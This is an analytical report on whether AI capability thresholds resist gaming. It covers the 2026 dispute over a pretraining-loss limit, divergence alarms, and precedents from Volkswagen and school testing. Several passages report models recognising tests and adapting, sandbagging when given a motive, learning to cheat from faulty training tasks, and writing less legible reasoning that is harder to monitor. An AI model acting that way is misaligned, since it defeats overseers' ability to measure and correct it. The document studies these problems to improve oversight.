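Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a newer result in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of openly available models. In a June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did,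 with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

The effects are probably larger for an index of bad behaviour than for one of capability, because training teaches models to behave well and rarely gives them a reason to fail capability tests. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, tested 11 models on more than 1,000 scenarios designed to elicit deception and similar conduct. The rate of risky behaviour ranged from about 14 to 73 percent and fell sharply between generations. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that newer models may increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them, so a falling rate doesn't necessarily mean that models are safer.

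An evaluator can test whether a model would choose to sandbag by giving it a motive. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which the model answers harmless data-analysis questions after reading that a high score will lead developers to remove some of its capabilities. If the model does worse after reading this, it has shown that it is willing to sandbag, but the result doesn't show that it has ever done so on an official test.

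### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The best-known precedent from outside AI is the software Volkswagen put in diesel cars it sold in the United States, starting with the 2009 model year. The software recognised when a car was being tested in a laboratory and turned the pollution controls up for the test, then down on the road.

Researchers outside the official testing process uncovered this. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to put portable instruments in diesel cars and drive them on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the laboratory. Regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation for more than a year, and a recall meant to fix the problem failed. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September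 2015, after regulators refused to approve its new diesel models.

About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In a 2016 settlement in the United States, the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, mostly on buying back or repairing cars and on reducing pollution. The next year it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. Two of its employees went to prison in the United States.

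The engineers exposed Volkswagen by measuring the same car in both conditions, a comparison Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend for AI. This was relatively easy for cars because anyone could obtain a Jetta, and it emitted nitrogen oxides whenever someone drove it. It is harder for AI because a model's dangerous abilities show up only when someone asks for them, and outsiders can't obtain a model that its developer keeps in-house.

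### Has any developer done this?

There is no public record of a developer suppressing a capability score to avoid a legal duty, which isn't surprising because no law yet sets a trigger on such a score. Companies already have some reason to prefer low scores, since they use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards their own policies require. There is no public evidence of deliberate suppression in those tests either, though breaking a voluntary policy is different from evading a law.

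The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance. The investigators in the UK exercise had the models' full weights and knew that some of the five might be sandbagging, and they still got most of them wrong. Outsiders usually have less access and less reason to be suspicious. Volkswagen sold its rigged cars for about six years before it confessed. However, unlike the researchers who hid abilities in these models, a company would have customers to keep and employees who might report it. It would also have to keep the full version running for its own use while showing the regulator the weaker one.

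## What did the 2026 dispute over a pretraining-loss limit show?

A regulator could try to avoid some of these problems by measuring a model earlier, before its developer trains it to follow instructions or take tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt a limit based partly on one such measure, pretraining loss. Anthropic and several outside writers replied within two weeks. Much of the argument was about how a developer could stay within the limit while its models kept improving.

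### How pretraining loss works

During pretraining, a language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Later training, including reinforcement learning, turns the resulting base model into an assistant that can write software or solve science problems. Pretraining loss measures only how well the base model predicts text it hasn't seen.

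Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives "chocolate" 50 percent, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it gives "chocolate" only 10 percent, the loss is 2.30. The average over all N tokens in the test text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity:

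loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and so on. OpenAI's loss figure for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is about 0.904, which corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 40 percent for the correct token. A loss of 0.69 would correspond to 50 percent.

Raschka points out that pretraining loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still matches the performance people see in practice.

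### Pachocki's proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, argued that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data. If surprising new abilities mainly appear as prediction improves, pretraining loss could warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Pachocki also argued that loss sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, and is available before potentially risky reinforcement learning begins.

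OpenAI started the process by publishing its own record of pretraining loss. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for the evaluator METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732.

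Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68, but did not know what they would be. At the recent pace, a developer at 0.732 would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four months. At the earlier pace, reaching 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 almost two and a half years.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki wanted a concrete milestone for this, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct). An industry standard would set the value of the first limit. The commitments would be voluntary, but a limit that could delay a company's next model would create much the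 same incentives as a regulatory trigger.

Pachocki's post itself named four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss in turn:

- Loss is hard to compare between companies.
- A loss figure doesn't correspond to any particular test result that would tell people what to do.
- Loss doesn't count progress made after pretraining.
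- Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

Pretraining loss is not linked to particular abilities, which is a serious problem for anyone choosing a limit. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. The choice is harder still because loss has an unknown floor, set by text that is inherently unpredictable, and a small fall near that floor could represent a large improvement. Larsen and colleagues worry less about these two difficulties because they see them as questions about when to impose a limit, and they think AI development should slow down now.

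### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Companies use different programs, called tokenizers, to divide text into tokens, and this difference alone can change a model's average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, the average losses are 0.80 and 0.50. A minimum allowed loss of 0.70 would stop only the second company.

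David Manheim, co-author of the classification of Goodhart effects described earlier, raised this objection on the day of the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models seem much closer to the line. OpenAI employees answered that the post wasn't a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers wasn't hard. Manheim agreed that the limit could be adjusted, but said a good-faith effort at a common rule shouldn't leave the other side to explain why the adjustment is needed.

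Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens is a simple adjustment that would give the two models in the example the same result. The same problem may affect OpenAI's record, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published graph doesn't correct for the change.

A loss figure also depends on the text used to measure it. Anthropic's loss record, published on December 4, runs from 0.313 for the first Claude model to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Anthropic's figures are far below OpenAI's, but this doesn't show that Claude predicts text better. A common limit would require every company to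 use the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could create a shared test set fairly easily.

The philosopher Toby Ord criticised OpenAI's use of code as the test text because newer models train more heavily on code and might get better at predicting it without improving as much elsewhere. Ivanov found some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which measured the losses of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. Losses on the three were closely related, although individual datasets within them sometimes agreed less well. A regulator would therefore do better to use a broad mixture of text than a single source, and to collect text written after the models' training data ended, as Ivanov did.

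### Gains that loss doesn't register

In the reply that accompanied Anthropic's loss record, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One was that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which he illustrated by comparing OpenAI's loss figures with the same models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | AECI score |
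|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason through problems before answering. GPT-4.5 had a better base model but less of this later training. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher.

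Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of about 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5. Kaplan concluded that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A high loss is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't capable. For a warning measure, this is worse than the reverse, because officials would rely on a high loss to decide that a model needs no attention.

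The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is a little unfair to the proposal, because GPT-4.5 might well have outperformed o3 if it had been given much more reinforcement learning. Stopping GPT-4.5 first, as the stronger base model, makes sense if the limit is meant to restrict how good a starting point developers have for later training, but not if it is meant to catch the most capable finished model.

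Loss also failed to track capability for long periods. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss was falling perhaps 4 to 10 times as fast as before, but the ECI did not speed up as much, according to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis. So officials couldn't simply use an old trend to convert loss into a capability score.

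Loss is still informative about capability. Anthropic's most capable internal model in November 2026 had both the company's lowest loss, 0.225, and its highest AECI score, 186.3. Even among recent models, though, a lower loss doesn't always come with a higher AECI score. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower AECI score (175.8 against 177.4).

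### Making the loss look worse

On gaming, Kaplan objected that a developer could easily raise its model's loss. Ordinary technical choices about the training schedule, training objective or data format can raise the loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. This would be suppression in the sense used for capability scores, except that the developer would make the model look less capable by raising the figure instead of lowering it.

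The commercial reasons that discourage developers from suppressing other scores mostly don't apply to pretraining loss. Customers don't choose a product for its base model's loss, and employees don't need a good figure to do their work. If suppression has almost no downside, developers benefit from it even when their models are far beyond the limit.

Kaplan argued that a company wanting a lower ECI score would have to make its product worse or lie, and that an auditor could catch a lie more easily. This contrast with pretraining loss is probably real but somewhat overstated, because a developer could also submit a weaker version of its model or skimp on elicitation. An auditor could at least compare the official result with the product on sale, whereas a base model usually has no public version.

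Average loss is also hard to interpret because a few very large errors can raise it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Anyone would notice that, but less extreme cases can also matter. If a model's probability for the correct token dropped from 50 to 0.1 percent on one token in every hundred, its average loss would rise by 0.062. A base model with a true loss of 0.70 would then look about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. A regulator who saw only the average couldn't tell this model from one that predicted slightly worse everywhere, but the large errors would stand out in the loss on each token.

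Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little more to bring out anything the company has obscured. The studies of password-locked models make this look promising, since short training often restored the models' hidden abilities. However, the researchers measured task performance, not pretraining loss, and Larsen and colleagues worry that some training data could worsen the loss in a way that is hard to undo.

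It may also be unclear what counts as gaming. A company might train its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, because it gets better results that way. The usual loss would then be a poor measure of the model, even though the company hadn't tried to mislead anyone. The auditors could know exactly what the company did and still disagree about whether it broke the rule.

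Manheim and Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Manheim's post, disagreed about how easily a developer could game a limit based on pretraining loss. Stein-Perlman thought it would be very easy, since a developer could surely worsen the loss while barely affecting the abilities it cares about. Manheim replied that a base model's loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agreed that a company could do it fairly trivially by deliberately sabotaging its results on a particular dataset. Their positions are closer than they first appear, because Manheim was comparing loss with the alternatives, many of which are also easy to game, while Stein-Perlman was asking whether a company that wanted to get past the limit could do so. Settling the matter would take an experiment on how far a developer could raise the loss without harming the finished model, and nobody in the exchange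 appears to have published one.

### Moving the work to another stage

A developer could also obey the limit honestly and shift its effort to another stage of training. Suppose a company had planned to spend 60 percent of its training budget on pretraining and 40 percent on reinforcement learning. Under a limit on loss, it changes the split to 30 and 70 percent. The base model is weaker, and the company reports its loss accurately, but the finished model may be as capable as the one it had planned.

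This doesn't involve falsifying or distorting the loss, so an audit wouldn't help, because the figure would be correct. It is Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem in reverse. The measure carries a penalty instead of a reward, so developers would move effort away from what it covers. The remedy is to measure or limit the work they move to as well.

Relabelling falls somewhere in between. Kaplan warned that companies might move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. They would be doing much the same work, but the limit would no longer cover it. A rule would need to define pretraining by what the model learns from, whatever the company calls each stage.

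The figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show that reinforcement learning can produce large gains, so a company that wanted to get around a pretraining-loss limit could use an existing method. They don't show that companies would shift work to it in response to a limit, because no limit existed when OpenAI built these models. OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning because it worked, which makes this drift rather than gaming in the terms used earlier.

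Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit would leave untouched, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The method was to fit an equation that predicts each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × date

Here, c is the yearly rise in scores among models with the same loss. The estimate was 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 percent as fast (interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

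"At most" matters because these developers weren't working under a cap, which would leave them more researchers and computing power for later training. If the extra effort raised the 6.9 points by half, to about 10.4, progress would continue at 78 percent of its former speed. But later training might run out of easy gains without better base models. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies, especially under a cap, and results from 19 models are weak evidence about such a large change in behaviour. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build even more capable systems despite the cap.

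### Would more reinforcement learning be more dangerous?

Kaplan's remaining objection was that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which he thinks is the more dangerous way to build a capable system. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so a mistake in a task's scoring can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of such tasks, and Kaplan said there was evidence that faulty ones had contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

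He also gave results from an automated audit of four Claude models that had gone through later training at the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what people intended). Haiku 5.5, with the smallest base model, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan interprets this to mean that stronger base models learn the intended lesson from alignment training more easily.

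This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledged. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it might have scored well partly because it behaved better when observed. Four models from one company aren't enough to separate that explanation from Kaplan's. They also show only what happens when base models improve and later training stays similar, whereas the worry is that a cap would make later training much more intensive.

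Stronger base models can also be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. Pachocki's milestone was meant to address this loss of oversight. Kaplan replied that the AI models used as monitors would improve along with the base models, and judged a cap on pretraining alone to be the greater risk. The published evidence isn't strong enough to show who is right.

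### Whether a limit that can be gamed is worth having

Larsen and colleagues concluded that companies should adopt a limit on pretraining loss, even though they could game it, if a reasonable third party settled disputes, a role Pachocki hadn't assigned to anyone. They think people would probably notice blatant gaming and could then improve the standard. They also think the proposal is incomplete because it doesn't limit later training, but not harmful, since developers could add further limits once they had agreed on one. But they think it would work less well than other ways of slowing AI development.

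One of Larsen and colleagues' main concerns was that researchers at companies under a cap would keep finding better training methods that they couldn't yet use. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, capabilities could jump quickly. Someone could also steal the methods and use them elsewhere. Larsen and colleagues would be much more favourable to a version that also restricted this build-up. They point out that almost every proposal for slowing AI has a similar problem, and that a temporary delay can still be worthwhile if it lasts long enough.

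Stein-Perlman gave more weight to that problem and thought limits on the capability of new models were fundamentally the wrong approach. He would rather cap the computing power companies use or, failing that, require a delay before they deploy new models. He also doubted Pachocki's milestone, because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Manheim agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough, and would start with a complete halt to training until developers had agreed on rules.

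Kaplan's alternative would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished system. Developers would track a capability score such as the ECI, test whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. Companies would also wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it to research more capable AI, an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

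These additions would close the gap that let o3 through, because a capability score includes the effects of reinforcement learning. They would also let developers game the limit by suppressing that score, a problem that a limit on loss alone avoids. But a developer hiding its progress would have to keep several figures consistent with one another. Between GPT-4o and o3, for example, the AECI score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002, and anyone following both numbers could have seen the mismatch.

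## Does an alarm based on divergence resist gaming better?

A regulator could turn that kind of mismatch into a divergence alarm. The regulator would predict each measurement of a model from the others, using past models as a guide, and investigate whenever the actual result was too far from the prediction. If a developer suppresses one score to stay under a trigger, the regulator can see the gap between that score and the rest, even if the total looks ordinary.

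### One score out of line

Take two tests, x and y, on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average for past models and each unit is one standard deviation. Among those models the two scores have a correlation of 0.9. The best straight-line prediction is then

predicted y = 0.9 × x

and actual scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.436. The gap is the actual y minus the predicted y. The regulator decides to investigate any gap of more than 2.5 of these standard deviations, which is about 1.09 units.

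| | x | y | Predicted y | Gap in standard deviations | Average of x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest scores | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Only y suppressed | 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | −3.0 | 1.25 |
| Both suppressed | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.76 |

Lowering y alone to 0.5 sets off the alarm, but lowering both scores equally leaves no gap, even though the average falls much further.

The alarm limits the gaming of a single score but doesn't prevent it. A developer could lower y to just above 0.71 and stay within the permitted gap, which would bring the average down from 1.9 to about 1.36. The example also slightly overstates how well the alarm works, because the model starts exactly on the prediction. Scores that haven't been gamed scatter around the prediction, and a developer whose model happens to be unusually good at y has more room to lower it. If the scatter follows a bell curve, a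 cut of 1.3 units would set off the alarm only about two-thirds of the time.

All this depends on the tests being closely correlated. At a correlation of 0.7, the prediction error rises to about 0.71, and a model with an x of 2 could have a reported y of −0.38, below the average of past models, without triggering an alarm. Adding more tests improves the prediction only modestly. With ten tests that all have correlations of 0.9 with one another, the error falls from 0.436 to about 0.33. The main benefit of extra tests is that a developer has to keep more scores consistent with one another.

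More tests also mean more false alarms. About 1.2 percent of honest results would fall outside the limit by chance, so a regulator that checked ten scores for each of 50 models should expect about six false alarms a year, even if nobody cheated.

### Lowering everything together

A developer can keep a gap from opening by moving several scores together, but this can cost more than gaming one score. In the invented three-part index, the cheapest way to lose 3 points was to take 10 points off component B, for $10 million. If an alarm forced the developer to lower all three components equally, taking 3 points off each would cost $12 million for A and $3 million each for B and C, or $18 million in all. If avoiding the legal duties saved $50 million, gaming would be profitable for models up to about 8 points above the trigger instead of 15.

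That calculation assumes the developer has to work on each component separately, which isn't always true. An early version of a model scores lower on everything, in roughly the usual proportions, because it is a weaker model. Weak elicitation could have much the same effect if it lowers every score about equally. So a divergence alarm is least useful against the simplest forms of suppression. It should do better against targeted suppression that market pressure does little to discourage, such as training a model to fail biology tests while leaving its programming ability intact.

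The alarm also doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A weak model with scores of −1 and −0.9 and a strong one with scores of 3 and 2.7 both have a gap of zero. If a new model were much better at everything at once, its scores would move along the prediction line and the alarm wouldn't go off, though this may be what worries a regulator most. A divergence alarm can therefore help protect a capability threshold but can't replace one.

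### Shifting what counts as normal

The regulator bases its prediction on past results, so a patient developer can influence it. Suppose the developer lowers y by another 0.3 units with each release, and the regulator then moves its prediction halfway towards the newest result.

| Release | Total suppression of y | Gap from the original prediction | Gap from the updated prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
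| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations. The fourth release would set off the alarm if the gap were measured against the original prediction. Measured against the updated prediction, the gap levels off at about 1.4, so the developer can continue indefinitely without setting it off.

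Basing the prediction on results from the whole industry helps the alarm resist gaming. If the prediction moves halfway towards the average result of five developers, four of them honest, the alarm sounds at the fifth release. But this protection disappears if the other four have the same incentive and respond the same way.

A regulator could instead freeze the original prediction, but then honest changes in training would cause false alarms. When OpenAI turned to large-scale reinforcement learning, its models' AECI scores rose sharply while pretraining loss barely moved, so a frozen prediction based on loss would have flagged each of the new reasoning models. The regulator would eventually have to refit its prediction to the new relationship between loss and AECI scores. A developer would have the best chance of shaping the result at that point, because the regulator would have only a handful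 of new models to fit.

Lasting differences between companies could also cause false alarms. Claude models have tended to do better at software than at mathematics, so a prediction fitted to all companies' models might regularly flag them. A separate prediction for each company would avoid this, but it would also let each company influence the baseline its models are judged against.

### High-stakes school tests

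Researchers have long made comparisons like these in American schools. In the 1990s several states began to judge schools by their pupils' scores on a state test, rewarding gains and penalizing failure. Researchers checked the gains against an audit test, which covers similar skills but carries few or no consequences. They have mostly used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federally sponsored test given to a sample of pupils across the country.

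Kentucky's average fourth-grade reading score rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test, while the national NAEP test showed no gain. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) cites these figures, from a 1995 study by Hambleton and others, as an example of how large score inflation can be. A rise of that size would move an average pupil past about 77 percent of the original group. Education Week (2008) dates the rise to 1992–94 and reports that NAEP scores fell slightly over the same period. According to the Hoover Institution, Kentucky's results on the ACT, a college entrance test, stayed flat throughout the decade, although the ACT covers older pupils.

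In a 1998 RAND study, *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Barron examined whether Kentucky's gains reflected real learning. Koretz and colleagues cite it, among other studies, as evidence of gains on state tests two to six times as large as those on NAEP.

Gaps like this can open without anyone falsifying a result. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, compare the weight each skill has in a test with the weight it deserves in a judgement about what pupils know. They define a skill's test weight as the amount by which the score changes when performance on that skill changes slightly:

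λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ

Here ζ is the test score and πᵢ is performance on skill i. For example, a mathematics test might cover only two of four equally important topics. If teachers shift lessons from the untested topics to the tested ones, pupils might gain 20 points on each tested topic and lose 10 on each of the others. The test score would then rise by 20 points, but knowledge of the whole subject would rise by only 5. The score would overstate the improvement in the subject even though each pupil's result on the tested topics was accurate.

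Koretz and Béguin call this reallocation. They distinguish it from coaching, which focuses on details of the test that don't matter to the subject. For instance, questions about Pythagoras's theorem usually have whole-number answers, so one test-preparation book advised pupils simply to learn the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13.

### The Texas comparison

Gains on the Texas state test were so large that they became known as the "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared them with NAEP results. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the group of pupils. On NAEP, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, much like the national trend. Fourth-grade mathematics was a partial exception. Texas pupils' NAEP scores in the subject rose by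 0.25 to 0.43 over an overlapping period, clearly more than in the country as a whole, although the state test showed an even bigger gain.

The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between black and white pupils. The gap narrowed on the state test but widened slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about twice as large on NAEP as on the state test.

Klein and colleagues had turned to these statewide figures because of an odd result from 20 Texas schools. About 2,000 fifth-graders there took the state tests in spring 1997 and three more tests from the researchers a few weeks later. The researchers then calculated how closely the schools' average scores on the tests agreed.

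| Pair of tests | Correlation across schools |
|---|---|
| State reading and state mathematics | 0.85 |
| Any two of the outside tests | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| A state test and an outside test | −0.07 to 0.21 |

The two state tests show what coordinated movement could look like. An alarm that compared only those tests would have found excellent agreement, even though both were only weakly correlated with any outside test. State mathematics results correlated more closely with state reading results than with those of another mathematics test. Among individual pupils, the state and outside tests agreed moderately well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53, so the mismatch was clear only in school averages. For an AI regulator, this suggests comparing results by developer as well as by model.

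Twenty schools are a small sample, and the true correlations between state and outside tests could easily have been as high as 0.5. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise because they hadn't chosen the schools to represent the state. They also didn't know what had caused the larger gap between the state test and NAEP, though they thought narrow preparation for the state test was a plausible cause.

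A gap can have innocent causes. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) found that differences in the skills and question formats of the two tests explained the extra improvement on the Texas test in fourth grade, but not in eighth. The fourth-grade gap may therefore have been harmless, while the eighth-grade gap looks more like inflation.

Researchers also read the NAEP results differently. Another team at RAND, the research organisation where Klein and colleagues worked, had celebrated Texas's NAEP gains earlier that year. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the conflict between the two studies, the second of which was published two weeks before the 2000 presidential election. The first team had asked how Texas compared with other states, while Klein and colleagues had asked whether the gains on the state test were believable.

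### How long the school gaps lasted

Kentucky's gap had opened by 1994. In December 1997, a spokeswoman for the state education department was still "real happy with the gains over the last five years" (White, 1997, *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*). By 1998 the legislature had replaced the test, according to Education Week (2001), which also says researchers thought the scores weren't accurate enough for judging schools. So the gap lasted about four years, and it was only one of the complaints about the test.

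New York responded a little faster. In three years, the average score on its eighth-grade mathematics test rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score did over the four years spanning that period. According to Koretz and colleagues, two of the state's top education officials then said publicly that the results were misleading and promised less predictable tests. Texas replaced its test in 2003, nine years after the start of the period that Klein and colleagues studied. Their paper can't have prompted the change, because the legislature ordered it in 1999, before the paper appeared.

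Such gaps have continued. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) analysed 628 pairs of two-year changes in state test and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. The estimated correlation between the two sets of changes was 0.47, or 0.61 since 2015, after allowing for measurement error. The true correlation could be higher because of unmeasured errors in the state figures.

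Their estimates also give a rough idea of how a formal alarm would have performed. Since 2015, the difference between a state's two results has had a standard deviation of about 0.085. An alarm set 2.5 standard deviations above the average gap of 0.05 would sound only when a state test outpaced NAEP by about 0.26 or more in two years. Kentucky's gap of 0.75 would have set it off easily. The Texas reading gap, which built up over four years, probably wouldn't have. The average gap could never set it off, because an alarm of this kind treats whatever all states share as normal, including any inflation.

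reardon and colleagues also had to deal with false alarms. They looked for undocumented changes in the state tests by picking out gaps of more than 0.15 standard deviations, and mixed in some cases with small gaps as a control. They then searched the records of each case without knowing which group it belonged to. A few of the large gaps turned out to come from real changes of test, and none of the small ones did. An AI regulator could investigate its alarms in the same way, so that a suspicious score doesn't influence how hard the investigators look for an excuse or an offence.

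### Fuel use on the road

In the European Union, car makers certify how much carbon dioxide each new model emits by testing it in a laboratory. Outsiders can check the figures against the fuel that drivers use, because burning a litre of petrol always releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide. The International Council on Clean Transportation did this with fuel records from drivers and leasing companies. It found that new cars emitted about 9 percent more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42 percent more in 2015.

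Average certified emissions fell from about 170 to 120 grams per kilometre over those years. Adding the gap back gives on-road emissions of about 185 and 170 grams, so actual emissions fell by about 15 grams rather than the certified 50.

Most of this didn't involve software that recognised a test. The old test procedure gave makers a lot of latitude, and they used more of it as carbon dioxide limits and taxes made a low figure more valuable. Some of the growth was probably drift, since features such as switching off the engine at a standstill could save more fuel in the laboratory than in ordinary driving.

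The gap grew by only two or three percentage points a year, so an alarm that compared each year with the last might never have sounded. The EU started to replace the laboratory test in September 2017, 16 years after the record began and four years after the Council's 2013 report on the gap.

The replacement gave makers a chance to manipulate a baseline. The EU planned to set its 2025 and 2030 limits as percentage cuts from a starting point based on the new test, so companies that had spent years pushing their figures down now had a reason to push them up. In 2018 the European Commission reported that makers were declaring emissions about 4.5 percent higher, on average, than the values measured in tests. A starting point 4.5 percent higher would make every later limit 4.5 percent looser. The final law based the starting point on measured values.

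### What makes a good comparison measure

The school and car comparisons worked as well as they did because the schools and car makers being judged had little reason or opportunity to change the comparison measure. NAEP results carried no rewards or penalties for individual schools, and outside organisers chose which schools took part. Each pupil also answered only a sample of the questions, so teachers had no single short test to prepare for. Car makers had no control over what drivers wrote in their fuel records.

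Pupils may not try very hard on a low-stakes test. Klein and colleagues argue that this matters less for changes over time, as long as effort stays about the same from year to year. The same reasoning applies to the fuel records, whose contributors may not drive like everyone else. For an AI model, the equivalent of effort is elicitation. A comparison score from a quick, low-effort test could be too low for reasons unrelated to gaming, so a regulator would have to elicit both scores with the same care.

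The comparison test also has to measure nearly the same ability, because a difference in content can look just like score inflation, as Jacob's fourth-grade result shows. But if the two tests have the same format and style, whatever a developer does to change the score on one will probably change the score on the other, and no gap will appear. A regulator needs tests that measure the same ability but whose scores a developer can't change by the same method, and meeting either requirement makes the other harder to meet.

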